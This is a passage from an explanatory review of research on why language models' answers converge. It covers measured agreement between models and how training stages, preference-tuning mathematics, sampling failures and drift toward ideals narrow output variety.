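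Two readers who both tend to mark early or short sentences will make some of the same choices even if they care about different things. The researchers therefore subtracted the overlap they would expect from the position and length of the chosen sentences. In a typical document, each reader or model chose 14 of 70 sentences. Beyond the expected overlap, two readers shared about 0.6 sentences, the median pair of models shared about 1.3, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, which are from rival companies, shared about 2.8.

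Agreement was clearly higher than the readers' in 99 of the 153 pairs of models, but lower than the readers' average in 28. The smallest models agreed with one another no more than readers did. Ten pairs of older summarising algorithms showed almost no agreement beyond the expected level, so the models' agreement is not just what any two automatic procedures would produce.

Part of the gap comes from how the researchers made the sets equal in size. Readers had often highlighted too many sentences, and the researchers removed the extra ones at random, whereas each model kept its top choices. When the researchers treated the models' choices the same way as the readers', agreement between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 fell by 40%, to about three times the readers' level. If the median pair's agreement fell by the same proportion, it would be only about 1.4 times the readers' level.

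The models were also told to rank sentences by importance, while the readers had no instruction. Two people with the same instruction might agree more than two people reading for their own reasons. Nakayashiki and Watanabe could not test this on the readers, but they changed the models' goal to predicting what a reader would highlight. The agreement between a model's choices under the new goal and its original choices was only 39% of the agreement between two runs with the original instruction. When the researchers reworded the instruction but kept the goal, the figure was 91%. A shared goal may therefore explain some of the agreement between models, although the new goal also made the models slightly worse at matching readers.

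No model matched readers' choices detectably better than another reader did, so the extra agreement between models must be mostly on sentences that readers don't particularly favour. The researchers looked for a type of sentence that only the models preferred, such as definitions, but none of the 11 features they tested reliably distinguished the models' choices from the readers' after allowing for length and position.

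### Are newer models more alike?

The census covers 58 models from six large developers, spanning several generations. The scores below are average surprisal in bits, where lower means more conformist.

| Family | Earlier model | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.11 (2.5 Pro) | 1.13 (3.6 Flash), 1.20 (3.8 Flash) |
| GPT | 2.06 (GPT-3.5) | 1.24 (GPT-6.1 Sol) |
| Qwen | 1.98 (2.5 72B) | 1.20 to 1.57 (Qwen 3 releases) |
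| Grok | 1.82 (4.20) | 1.17 (4.5), 1.20 (4.7) |
| Claude | 2.29 (3 Haiku) | 1.00 (Opus 4.5), 1.98 (Sonnet 5.5) |
| DeepSeek | 1.61 (V3-0324) | 3.23 (V3.2), 1.81 (V4 Pro) |

Four of the six families became more conformist. DeepSeek's scores rose and fell with no clear direction. Claude's fell to the lowest in the census with Opus 4.5, then rose in the fifth generation. The rise was uneven. Fable 5 scored 1.76 and Opus 5 scored 1.67, but Sonnet 5 stayed at 1.19 and Opus 5.5 at 1.35.

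Across all six families, later models tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.27 between release order and score. But this comparison mixes companies' flagships with their smaller, cheaper models. The drop for Gemini, for example, is between a Pro model and a Flash model. When Parikh compared flagships with flagships and small models with small models, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which could easily be chance. It is stronger without Claude, at −0.40, but Parikh decided to exclude Claude only after seeing the results. The census therefore supports a decline in particular families, but not a general trend.

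Older models might also score higher simply because most of the models in the census are recent. If common answers change over time, an old model will look unusual among new ones. Parikh checked this by scoring every model against equal numbers of models from three periods, and the ranking hardly changed.

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, avoided the problem by comparing models only with others released around the same time. They used 68 models from March 2023 to July 2026 and measured the distance between replies from different companies' models as one minus their cosine similarity. When models listed unusual uses for ten everyday objects, this distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. For the 100 queries from Jiang and colleagues, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

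The trend's direction did not depend on the choice of models, as it was the same in all 1,000 repetitions in which the researchers picked one model at random from each company in each period. The cause is less certain. The researchers treated each list of uses as one text, so models whose lists had only become more alike in layout or length would also show a shorter distance. They also balanced the companies but not the tiers, the factor that weakened the trend in the census.

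The highlighting study has a similar problem. Two models from 2026 agreed with each other about three times as much as two from 2024. But the 2024 models were mostly open and included none of the strongest, while most of the 2026 models were closed and half were among the strongest. Nakayashiki and Watanabe say they cannot separate the effect of age from these differences. When they later tested four more OpenAI models released over a few months, agreement did not rise with release date. They also found that newer models agreed more with readers, by nearly the same factor, so the models were not simply drifting away from people.

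In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) examined factual claims instead of creative ideas and found that variety increased over time. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests, such as a request for an essay, on each of 155 topics. Another model split the 1.7 million replies into 70 million claims, and the researchers grouped claims with the same meaning. They adjusted the samples so that each covered a similar proportion of what the model would say, then calculated the effective number of claims for each model and topic.

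This number rose from generation to generation in OpenAI's models, Llama and Gemma, but not in Qwen. The largest increases came with Gemma 3 and GPT-5.

The result is compatible with the finding that models are becoming more alike, because the two studies measure different things. Wright and colleagues measured the variety of claims within each model, while Patel and colleagues measured the distance between models from different companies. Suppose two models once made ten claims each about a topic, with no overlap, and their successors both make the same twenty claims. Each model would have become more varied, but the two would have become more alike. The tasks also differ, and a model could learn more facts about a country without coming up with more uses for a fork.

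Every model still had a narrower range than a web search. The top 40 Google results for a topic contained an effective 3,110 claims on average, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the model with the widest range. The true gap is probably larger, since the sample of web pages was less complete. This doesn't show that a model has a narrower range than a person, because 40 web pages usually have many authors. But someone who uses one assistant instead of a web search has a smaller range of claims to draw on, even after asking in many different ways.

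Larger models did worse on this measure. Wright and colleagues estimate about 1,130 effective claims per topic for small models, 910 for medium ones and 720 for large ones. They suggest that larger models memorise more and so return to the same material, but they did not test this. Giving models passages from search results added about 660 claims on average.

Some of the missing variety is local knowledge. The researchers matched the models' claims about eight countries to Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. For five countries, the models covered a significantly wider range of the English articles' claims than of the local-language articles' claims, and the reverse was not true for any country. But the requests were all in English, and the models might have produced more of the local claims if asked in the local language.

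## What pushes a model's answers toward the typical one?

An assistant's training has several stages, and any of them could make its answers more typical. To find out which ones do, researchers mostly use open model families such as OLMo and Tülu, whose developers publish a copy of the model after each stage. The developers of the leading assistants don't publish these, so conclusions about their models depend on assuming that they resemble the open ones.

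### Favourites in the base model

Base models already tend to favour the assistants' most common answer over other answers that assistants often give. For each of the 96 census categories, Parikh took the most popular answers among the 105 models, about six per category, and measured the probability that several open base models gave to each. The base models ranked the assistants' most common answer first in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. All the candidates came from assistants, so a base model may still prefer a tree that wasn't among them to "oak".

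Word frequency alone doesn't explain this preference. The modal answer was the recorded answer most common in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is more common in ordinary text than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of 828 answers for vegetables. Overall word frequency is a crude measure, though, because a model learns how often a word follows a particular context, and Parikh did not count how often each word appears as an example of a vegetable.

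Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, made base models answer like assistants by changing only the prompt. They sampled 100 metaphors on each of five topics from three small base models. When the prompt began a metaphor about time, Llama 3.1 completed it with varied comparisons, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, 87% of Llama's metaphors compared time to a river, and 85% of OLMo 3's compared it to a thief. Other topics produced less agreement, and the most common comparison for nostalgia made up only 16–31% of metaphors, depending on the model.

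A model can therefore give the narrow set of answers before post-training, but it may not have learned them from human writing. The web now contains many replies by assistants, and a base model that reads "Sure! Happy to help." may continue with the clichés of earlier assistants. Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge, and Fortier and colleagues suggest this may be because its pretraining data contained more assistant-style text.

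### What supervised fine-tuning adds

In the census, the largest move towards other models' answers came with supervised fine-tuning. Parikh asked each published stage of OLMo 3.1 32B every question 20 times and scored the answers against those of the 105 models.

| Stage | Average surprisal (bits) | Answers matching the modal answer | Entropy of the stage's own answers (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
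| Base model | 5.88 | 23% | 3.19 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.44 | 54% | 1.35 |
| Preference tuning | 2.18 | 58% | 1.15 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.15 | 57% | 1.09 |

An entropy of 3.19 bits corresponds to about nine equally common answers, and 1.35 bits to between two and three. Two smaller models also changed most at supervised fine-tuning. The surprisal of OLMo 3 7B fell from 5.82 to 3.74 bits at that stage and ended at 3.26. That of Tülu 3 8B fell from 8.69 to 5.62 bits, then rose to 5.92.

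The first step looks larger than it is because the base models could only continue raw text, so part of the drop comes from the model learning to answer at all. Comparing the probabilities of the candidate answers avoids this problem and shows a smaller change. Supervised fine-tuning strengthened OLMo 3.1 32B's existing preferences more than it changed them. The model ranked the modal answer first in 68% of categories both before and after fine-tuning, while that answer's share of the candidates' probability rose from 44% to 58%.

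To test this, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples and 30 examples of metaphors, none of which concerned the five test topics or used the comparisons they expected to see. The tuned model still had a favourite comparison for four of the five topics, and it could not have copied these favourites from the examples.

They then added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When the added metaphor used the model's existing favourite comparison, that comparison rose to between 48% and 92% of the model's metaphors, depending on the topic, but when it used the model's sixth choice, that choice stayed between 1% and 12%. The model did not adopt food comparisons, such as "time is a sandwich", at all, and went on comparing time to a river.

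Supervised fine-tuning can introduce new favourites to a model, as well as reveal and amplify existing ones. Fortier and colleagues conclude that it can't introduce them, but in their own follow-up, the model learned an implausible metaphor about time after they repeated it five to seven times in the training data. Real fine-tuning sets contain millions of examples, so they can easily repeat an idea that often.

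OLMo may have learned to favour "serendipity" this way. When Parikh asked the OLMo 3.1 32B base model to pick any word, it never chose "serendipity" in 199 valid answers. After supervised fine-tuning, it chose "serendipity" more often than any other word, in 14% of answers, though later training stages reduced this to 2%. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, but some of those show a model using an invented random-word tool that returns "serendipity" most often. Parikh did not retrain the model without these examples, so the link is only a correlation.

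Hamilton and Mimno traced a cliché in models' stories, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of one open model. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites their work.

Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, found a similar pattern with random choices. They gave OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 fifteen tasks, such as rolling a die or naming a random digit, and tested each task with 100 different introductory phrases. The base models' answers depended heavily on the phrase, so that the most likely digit was 7 with one phrase and 1 with another. After supervised fine-tuning, the phrase had little effect, and the answers closely followed a distribution that the base model had already produced with one of the 100 phrases. Later training stages then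 moved more probability onto the most likely answers in that distribution.

Samanta and colleagues chose the matching base distribution after seeing the fine-tuned one, and with 100 to choose from, they were likely to find a fairly close match. Their finding that the differences between phrases disappear is stronger because it does not depend on that choice. They also report that a distribution found in one family's base model can predict where another family's answers settle. If so, similar base models could lead different companies' assistants to favour the same answers.

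### Does preference tuning matter more?

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, blames preference tuning instead. Liu sampled several replies to each question in a factual set, grouped replies with similar wording, and counted the questions whose replies all fell into one group. For Zephyr, a model built on Mistral 7B, the share of such questions was 0.0% in the base model, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference tuning. For Tülu 3, the share was only 0.5% at the end of post-training.

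This measure detects only complete uniformity. A model that went from nine common answers to two would still score zero, so the measure could miss most of the change that Parikh found. But Liu also measured Zephyr's uncertainty about each next token. Its entropy, in natural-log units, fell from 1.175 to 1.055 with supervised fine-tuning, then to 0.776 with preference tuning. Preference tuning therefore does seem to have narrowed Zephyr's output more than supervised fine-tuning did.

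A model's training data may push its answers toward the typical one. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared three versions of OLMo 3 7B on 15 tasks. They measured diversity as the average embedding distance between 16 replies to the same prompt. The Think version learned from long written-out reasoning produced by two other models. The Instruct version learned from more varied sources and answers directly. RL-Zero skipped both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning.

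| Version | Change at supervised fine-tuning | Change at preference tuning | Change at reinforcement learning | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

All changes are percentages of the base model's variety. Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training in the same order but lost variety at different stages. The comparison is imperfect because the team built Instruct from the fine-tuned Think model. Training on broader data restored some of the variety that Think had lost.

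Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the comparison using only correct answers. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of the variety lost there was among acceptable answers. On a set of programming problems, only 38% remained.

The losses were especially large on questions about values. On PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes contested topics, Think lost 78% of the base model's variety. Its replies had become similar as measured by embeddings, but a classifier still detected many contradictions between them. Either Think still took different positions or it was inconsistent, and the researchers could not tell which. Instruct's replies contradicted one another less, which suggests that its positions had narrowed too.

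### Why preference tuning can sharpen a distribution

Preference tuning usually tries to earn a high reward without moving too far from a reference model, typically the model as it was before this stage. If p(y) is the probability that the new model gives to answer y, r(y) is the reward for that answer, and p_ref(y) is the reference model's probability, training tries to maximise

$$J(p)=\sum_y p(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

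The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far p has moved from the reference. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and the logarithm is natural. To find the best distribution, define

$$p^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this equation for r(y) and substituting the result into J gives

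$$J(p)=\beta\log Z-\beta\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p^*(y)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on p. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between p and p\*, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. The optimum is therefore p\*, the reference distribution multiplied by an exponential function of the reward. Direct preference optimisation fits a model of the same form, as Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) note in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*.

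Now suppose that raters have a typicality bias, meaning that they prefer familiar text when quality is equal. The reference model's probability can stand in for familiarity. If q(y) is the quality of an answer and α is the strength of the bias, the reward is

$$r(y)=q(y)+\alpha\log p_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

$$p^*(y)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{q(y)/\beta}$$

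When several answers are equally good, the quality factor is the same for all of them, and preference tuning raises their probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. If α equals β, the power is 2, and four equally good answers with probabilities of 60, 25, 10 and 5% end up at about 83, 14, 2 and 0.6%, the same result as halving the temperature. If α is twice β, the first answer reaches 93%.

Because temperature acts on single tokens and not on whole answers, raising it can't reliably undo this sharpening in longer texts.

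### Do raters have a typicality bias?

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) identifies typicality bias in preference data as a major cause of mode collapse. It draws on findings in cognitive psychology that people tend to favour what is familiar, then looks for the same tendency in annotators' recorded preferences between answers.

Because correct answers may also be more probable, the test compared answers matched on correctness, according to Skobelev and colleagues' summary. Even then, annotators tended to favour the answer that was more probable under a base model. In the model above, if two answers have the same quality, their rewards differ by α times the difference in their log probabilities, so the strength of the annotators' preference for more probable answers is an estimate of α.

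However, equally correct answers can differ in clarity or relevance. If clearer answers are also more probable, the estimate of α will include some preference for real quality. How much a model's answers narrow also depends on β, because the power depends on α/β, so a weak bias can have a large effect if the penalty is also weak. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not remove the bias, because a reward model that predicted them perfectly would reproduce it.

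### Small differences in reward

Preference tuning can concentrate answers even if raters have no typicality bias. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the optimum to work out the odds between any two answers, a and b:

$$\frac{p^*(a)}{p^*(b)}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(a)}{p_{\text{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

When β is 0.02, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies an answer's odds by e⁵, or about 148. At 0.001, a value the researchers describe as common, the same advantage multiplies them by more than 10⁴³. Even if raters only slightly prefer an answer, or a reward model scores it only slightly higher, the trained model will give that answer nearly every time.

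This doesn't necessarily favour the conventional answer. Suppose the fourth answer in the earlier example, the least likely at 5%, earns a reward 0.1 higher than the other three. With β at 0.02, its probability rises to about 89%, while the favourite's falls from 60% to about 7%. The two are equally likely when β is about 0.04, and with a stronger penalty than that the favourite keeps its lead.

When two answers earn equal rewards, the exponential factor is 1 and the odds between them don't change. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, for example, often gives every correct solution the same reward. The training removes wrong answers, but at the optimum a common correct method that was 12 times as likely as a rare one is still 12 times as likely.

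Maximising reward, not the KL penalty, pushes a model's answers together. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that maximising reward without a penalty makes a model's distribution collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure to maximising average reward, which the penalty only counteracts.

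*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer that is possible under the reference model keeps a probability above zero. This is consistent with the result of GX-Chen and colleagues, because an answer with odds of one in 10⁴³ is still possible even though no user will ever see it.

All these results describe the optimum, and real training may stop well before reaching it. The reinforcement learning stage of OLMo's Think version had no KL penalty, so the pressure to collapse should have been strong. Yet Karouzos and colleagues found that variety rose slightly in that stage. The derivation explains how preference tuning could narrow a model's answers, but measuring the size of the effect requires comparing real models.

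### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

A model whose answers have narrowed may still be able to describe the alternatives. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. In 200 separate calls at temperature 1, it always answered A. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply, it gave the correct split.

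Total variation distance measures these errors as half the sum of the absolute differences between the target probabilities and the model's. Always answering A when the target is 70% A and 30% B gives a distance of 0.3. Across five tasks, eight ways of asking for one answer at a time had average distances between 0.43 and 0.52. Asking for the probabilities, or for a list of examples, reduced the distance to 0.03.

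The description task was much easier, because the prompt had already stated the target and the model only had to repeat it. The researchers' test with opinion surveys is more informative, because the model had to supply the distribution itself. They had GPT-4o answer 100 survey questions in the role of 100 different people and pooled the replies. The average distance from the real survey results was 0.46. Asking it once for the distribution of public opinion reduced the distance to 0.22. The error was still substantial, but the reduction shows that the model's individual answers left out variation that it could partly describe.

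Raising the temperature would not have solved the problem. In some of the tests with stated targets, the model's first choice was more than a million times as likely as its second. Recovering a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, but the highest available setting was 2. If the model had started from the correct split, its probabilities would have to have been raised to a power of about 17 to become this uneven. A typicality bias that squares the probabilities would produce a split of about 84/16, so it can't be the whole explanation here.

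Jang and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training. For OLMo 2, the average distance from the stated targets was 0.236 in the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after preference tuning and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. The first two post-training stages each increased the distance by about 0.09. An assistant version of Mistral 7B, which its developers describe as having only supervised fine-tuning, had a distance of 0.45, compared with 0.20 for its base model. Preference tuning therefore isn't necessary for the distance to increase.

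To check whether more training of any kind would cause the decline, the researchers also tested a version of Qwen2.5 whose developers had continued its pretraining on trillions of tokens, mostly without instructions. Its distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, while the assistant built from the same base reached 0.540. In another test, they added only part of the weight change from post-training, and the model sampled worse the more of it they added. These results are strong evidence that training a model to follow instructions causes the failure, at least in these families. The base models weren't reliable either, since they all missed both of the more complicated targets.

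In an earlier study, *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) found the same failure in other assistants. They asked models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. When the requested probability of "1" was 49%, the answer was "0" nearly every time. All eight models switched abruptly from "0" to "1" near 50%, and raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature to 2 made almost no difference.

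Gemini concentrated its answers on whichever option the prompt made slightly more likely, even when it otherwise favoured the other one. When asked for a 50/50 split between "sun" and "moon", it strongly favoured "sun". When the requested share of "sun" dropped to 49%, it stopped choosing "sun" altogether.

Yang and Zhang also gave five models a practical problem in which 1,000 fragments of genetic material had matched gene A and 1,500 had matched gene B. One more fragment fitted both genes equally well, and the models had to assign it to one of them so that the final totals would reflect the true proportions. The models correctly worked out that they should choose A 40% of the time, but they almost always chose B. B is the better guess for a single fragment, but choosing it every time for thousands of fragments would make the totals wrong.

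Yang and Zhang suspect that reinforcement learning on questions with one correct answer produced or strengthened this behaviour. But they did not compare training stages, and the Mistral result suggests that supervised fine-tuning can be enough.

### Does reasoning make answers more conventional?

Parikh tested 25 census models with reasoning both on and off. Their answers averaged 1.54 bits of surprisal with it on and 2.10 with it off, so a typical answer was about one and a half times as common among other models when reasoning was on. Each model kept the same weights, so differences in training can't explain the gap. But random variation also raises surprisal, so part of the gap may come from reasoning making each model more consistent without changing the answer it gives most often.

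Other studies have not found the same effect in longer texts. Mozo Quesada and colleagues collected 44,782 stories from 20 models and found that turning on reasoning left the concentration of character names unchanged. Karouzos and colleagues found that preventing OLMo's Think models from reasoning did not restore the variety of their final answers. Variety rose slightly only in stories and on one test of following instructions, while accuracy fell by 8% to 32% on the six tasks with checkable answers.

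These results may be compatible. Parikh measured how common an answer was among other models, while the other two studies measured variety in a model's own output. Karouzos and colleagues also used their models in a way the models had not been trained for. A model asked for a single word can't consider alternatives unless it reasons first, so reasoning may affect one-word answers more than stories. On present evidence, reasoning increases conformity in short answers, but it doesn't explain why assistants' answers are less varied than those of base models.

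### When training widens the range

Post-training doesn't always reduce variety. Skobelev and colleagues studied the probability that two answers to the same question match, and worked out how errors in learning affect it. If p is the true distribution, q is the one a model learns from a limited sample, and b is the average error in q over many repetitions of the training, then

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_y q(y)^2=\sum_y p(y)^2+\text{variance of }q+\sum_y b(y)^2+2\sum_y p(y)\,b(y)$$

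The variance and the squared errors always make matches more frequent, which makes the model look less diverse. The last term can be negative, for example when the model underestimates the probability of common answers. If it is negative enough, the model is too diverse. In one experiment, small models trained from scratch were too diverse with the least data and too uniform with more.

The researchers then fine-tuned four small assistants on answers from three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, two answers from the same assistant matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did, for three of the four assistants. The fourth started close to the human rate, but a small amount of fine-tuning made its answers much too uniform. With more than about 3,000 training examples, all four came within 10% of the human rate on every survey. On programming problems, two of the assistants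 started out more varied than human programmers, and fine-tuning reduced their variety.

Learning from examples can narrow a model's answers, but it can also restore variety if the examples are varied and there are enough of them. This supports Karouzos and colleagues' finding that the source of the data matters. Thousands of survey respondents disagree with one another in ways that the two models behind OLMo's Think data probably do not.

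DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 show how much later training can change the result. Both come from the same original base, but V3-0324 scored 1.61 bits in Parikh's census and V3.2 scored 3.23. V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in only 7. DeepSeek had trained V3.2 further and used a new reinforcement learning recipe.

Most of this difference came from how widely the models sampled. When Parikh requested temperature 0, their scores moved closer together, to 1.48 bits for V3-0324 and 2.03 for V3.2. But at the normal setting, the two models' most frequent answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories, so the later training also changed many of those answers.

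## Do answers drift toward the average or toward an ideal?

Training pulls a model's answers toward typical ones, but "typical" has several meanings. Suppose ten people watch 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6 and 12 hours of television a day. The mean is 3.5 hours, and the mode, or most common value, is 1 hour. Someone asked for the best example of a typical viewer might choose 3 hours, and a doctor might call 2 hours ideal. A drift toward any of these numbers would make a model's answers less varied than the ten people's, but only a drift toward the ideal would add a value judgement to a factual question.

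Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, argue that models drift toward ideals. In their theory, a model's choice among many options depends on how common each option is (the descriptive part) and how good it is supposed to be (the prescriptive part). If they are right, an answer can misrepresent what people do and still be conventional, because it matches what people think they ought to do.

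### Average and ideal in human judgement

The theory comes from psychology, where Bear and Knobe found in *Normality* (2017) that people's idea of a normal amount combines what they think is average with what they think is ideal. PBS's *What do you think is normal* describes a test with an invented hunting tool, the "stagnar", that participants had no earlier beliefs about. Most estimated its average length fairly accurately, but their idea of a "normal" stagnar mixed the average with the ideal.

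Phillips, Morris and Cushman argued in 2019 that people never consider most of their options, and that the few that come to mind tend to be both likely and good. In 2020, Bear, Bensinger and colleagues tested this on 1,200 people. They showed each participant 100 amounts, in minutes, of an invented activity called "flubbing", with a health grade for each, and asked for the first amount that came to mind. When high or low amounts had the best grades, participants' answers were closer to those amounts than their own estimates of the average were. When a middling amount had the best grade, the answers and the estimates did not detectably differ.

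The formula that best fitted their data multiplies how common an amount is, p(x), by an exponential function of its value, v(x):

$$P(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{v(x)}$$

The optimum of preference tuning has the same form, where p(x) is the reference model's probability and v(x) is the reward divided by β. If raters reward answers that describe desirable behaviour, preference tuning should produce this kind of mixture.

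### The same questions put to a language model

Sivaprasad and colleagues ask a model three separate questions about a quantity such as daily hours of television. One asks for the average (A), another for the ideal (I), and the last for a sample (S), such as the first number that comes to mind. The drift is

$$\alpha=(A-S)\times\text{sign}(A-I)$$

The difference between the sample and the average is positive when the sample falls on the same side of the average as the ideal. Dividing it by the distance between the average and the ideal gives a scale on which the average is 0 and the ideal is 1. For television, the model's average was 3.36 hours, its ideal 1.85 and its sample 3.25, so the sample was about 7% of the way from the average to the ideal.

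An early version of the paper, from 2024, covered 36 quantities from the human research, and 24 of the samples fell on the ideal side. If both sides were equally likely, the chance of at least 24 would be 0.033. This is weak evidence, because a two-sided test, which also allows for drift away from the ideal, gives a probability of about 0.065.

The researchers later extended the test to 500 concepts in areas such as education, health and travel. They asked GPT-4 each question ten times and averaged the answers. They excluded 10 concepts for which the prompts failed and 46 for which the average and ideal were equal. Of the remaining 444 samples, 304 (68%) fell on the ideal side, far more than chance would explain.

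Other models gave similar results, with shares from 54% for the Llama 2 7B base model to 78% for the assistant version of Llama 3 70B. In all five pairs of Llama models, the assistant's share was 3 to 11 percentage points higher than the base model's. But four of the five base models were already significantly above 50%, so post-training can't be the only cause.

### Is the ideal just a small number?

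A model could pass this test without having any ideals if it gave a small number whatever the question. In the table for the original 36 quantities, 25 of the samples lie between 2.4 and 4, including 3.2 hours of sleep a night and 3.7 calories a day. When the researchers repeated the test at temperature 0 with 40 quantities, the sample was exactly 3 for 30 of them. The model also gave zero as the ideal for 19 of the 36 original quantities, including lies told and parking tickets, so a small default number could easily look like a drift toward the ideal.

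The problem is serious because replacing every sample in the table with 3, without considering what is good or bad, would put 26 of the 36 samples on the ideal side, compared with 24 for the model. The model's samples also fell on the ideal side more often when the ideal was below the average (22 of 30) than when it was above (2 of 6).

People's answers don't have this pattern. In the human data that Sivaprasad and colleagues reprint, people's first number was on the ideal side of the average for 28 of 39 quantities, including 6 of the 7 with an ideal above the average. The numbers were also plausible, with averages of 7.3 hours of sleep and 1,859 calories.

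The default number also weakens the paper's claim that models and people have different ideals. That claim rests partly on a correlation of −0.02 between the model's drift and people's across these quantities. If the model answers about 3 to nearly everything, the correlation is weak evidence about its ideals.

The 500-concept test is harder to dismiss because it includes many quantities where more is better, such as trees planted or visits to museums. For these, a model that defaulted to small numbers would usually land below the average, away from the ideal. But the test also includes many quantities where less is better, and the paper lists the concepts without the model's answers, so it doesn't show whether the drift occurred in both directions.

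A drift toward the mode could also look like a drift toward the ideal. Seven of the ten television viewers watch less than the mean of 3.5 hours, so a viewer chosen at random has a 70% chance of being on the ideal side. Averaging ten random draws would remove most of this effect, but not if the model gave the modal answer every time, as GPT-4o did when Jang and colleagues asked it to follow a 70/30 split. They argue that this sampling failure is a more direct cause of the distortions other researchers found in simulated survey respondents. It could also explain part of the gap between averages and samples here.

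The wording of the prompts is another problem. For the original quantities, the sample prompt uses the phrase "number of hours of TV for a person to watch in a day", which is the ideal prompt without the word "ideal" and can be read as a request for a recommendation. The average prompt uses "a person watches" instead. Many of the 500 concepts are worded like the sample prompt, such as "number of sugary drinks to consume in a week", although the paper's main example of a sample prompt uses the neutral "watches".

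The researchers also asked GPT-4, in the role of a doctor, for recovery times for 35 sets of symptoms. In 26 cases, its answer differed from its own average in the direction of the ideal, usually by being shorter. The researchers warn that hospitals relying on such answers could discharge patients too early. But many of the differences are only about half a week. Of the 34 averages in the paper's table, 27 end in exactly .5, as they would if the model had given a range such as 12 to 13 weeks and the researchers had used the midpoint. Rounding 12.5 down to 12 would then count as a drift toward an ideal of 12. Rounding down can't explain the four cases where the ideal was longer than the average, because the answer was also longer than the average in all four.

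### An invented hobby

An experiment with an invented hobby, "glubbing", avoids most of these problems. Sivaprasad and colleagues gave GPT-4 the glubbing hours of 100 imaginary people, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 15. Each number had a grade beside it, from A+ to D−. The best grades went to high numbers in one condition, low numbers in another, and numbers near the mean in a control condition. The researchers then asked the model to pick a sample number of hours, 100 times per condition.

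GPT-4's picks averaged 46.7 when high numbers were best, 36.5 when low numbers were best and 45.0 in the control. It estimated the average at close to 45 in every condition, so it had not misread the data. Its picks did not shift significantly when the grades were random or absent.

A default of 3 can't explain these results. A drift toward the mode can't either, because a normal distribution has the same mean and mode. When the researchers moved the best grade up in steps of ten, the samples tended to move with it. The shift also appeared with ten other wordings of the request, including one that told the model to follow the distribution, though the size of the shift varied. When low numbers were best, these wordings produced picks 1.3 to 5.9 hours below the reported average, compared with 8.5 hours in the main experiment.

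The shifts don't fit the formula from the human research very well. If value rises or falls by k with each extra hour, multiplying a normal distribution by the exponential of value moves its mean by k times the variance, which is 225 here. The upward shift of 1.8 hours implies a k of about 0.008, while the downward shift of 8.5 hours implies about 0.038, although the grades were close to mirror images. The rest of the prompt may explain the difference. Besides the grades, it includes doctors who either recommend as much glubbing as possible or warn of "serious health risks", and the warning may have had more influence.

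Results from other models also complicate the theory.

| Model | Average pick, low numbers best | Control | Average pick, high numbers best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36.5 | 45.0 | 46.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 37.3 | 44.9 | 46.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35.4 | 44.5 | 46.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 36.8 | 44.5 | 46.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1 | 44.2 | 54.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.9 | 43.8 | 54.2 |

All six models picked numbers 7 to 11 hours higher when high numbers were best than when low numbers were best. But when low numbers were best, Mistral did not pick below-average numbers, and Mixtral picked numbers significantly above its reported average. Stated values therefore affected every model's picks but did not always move them from the average toward the ideal.

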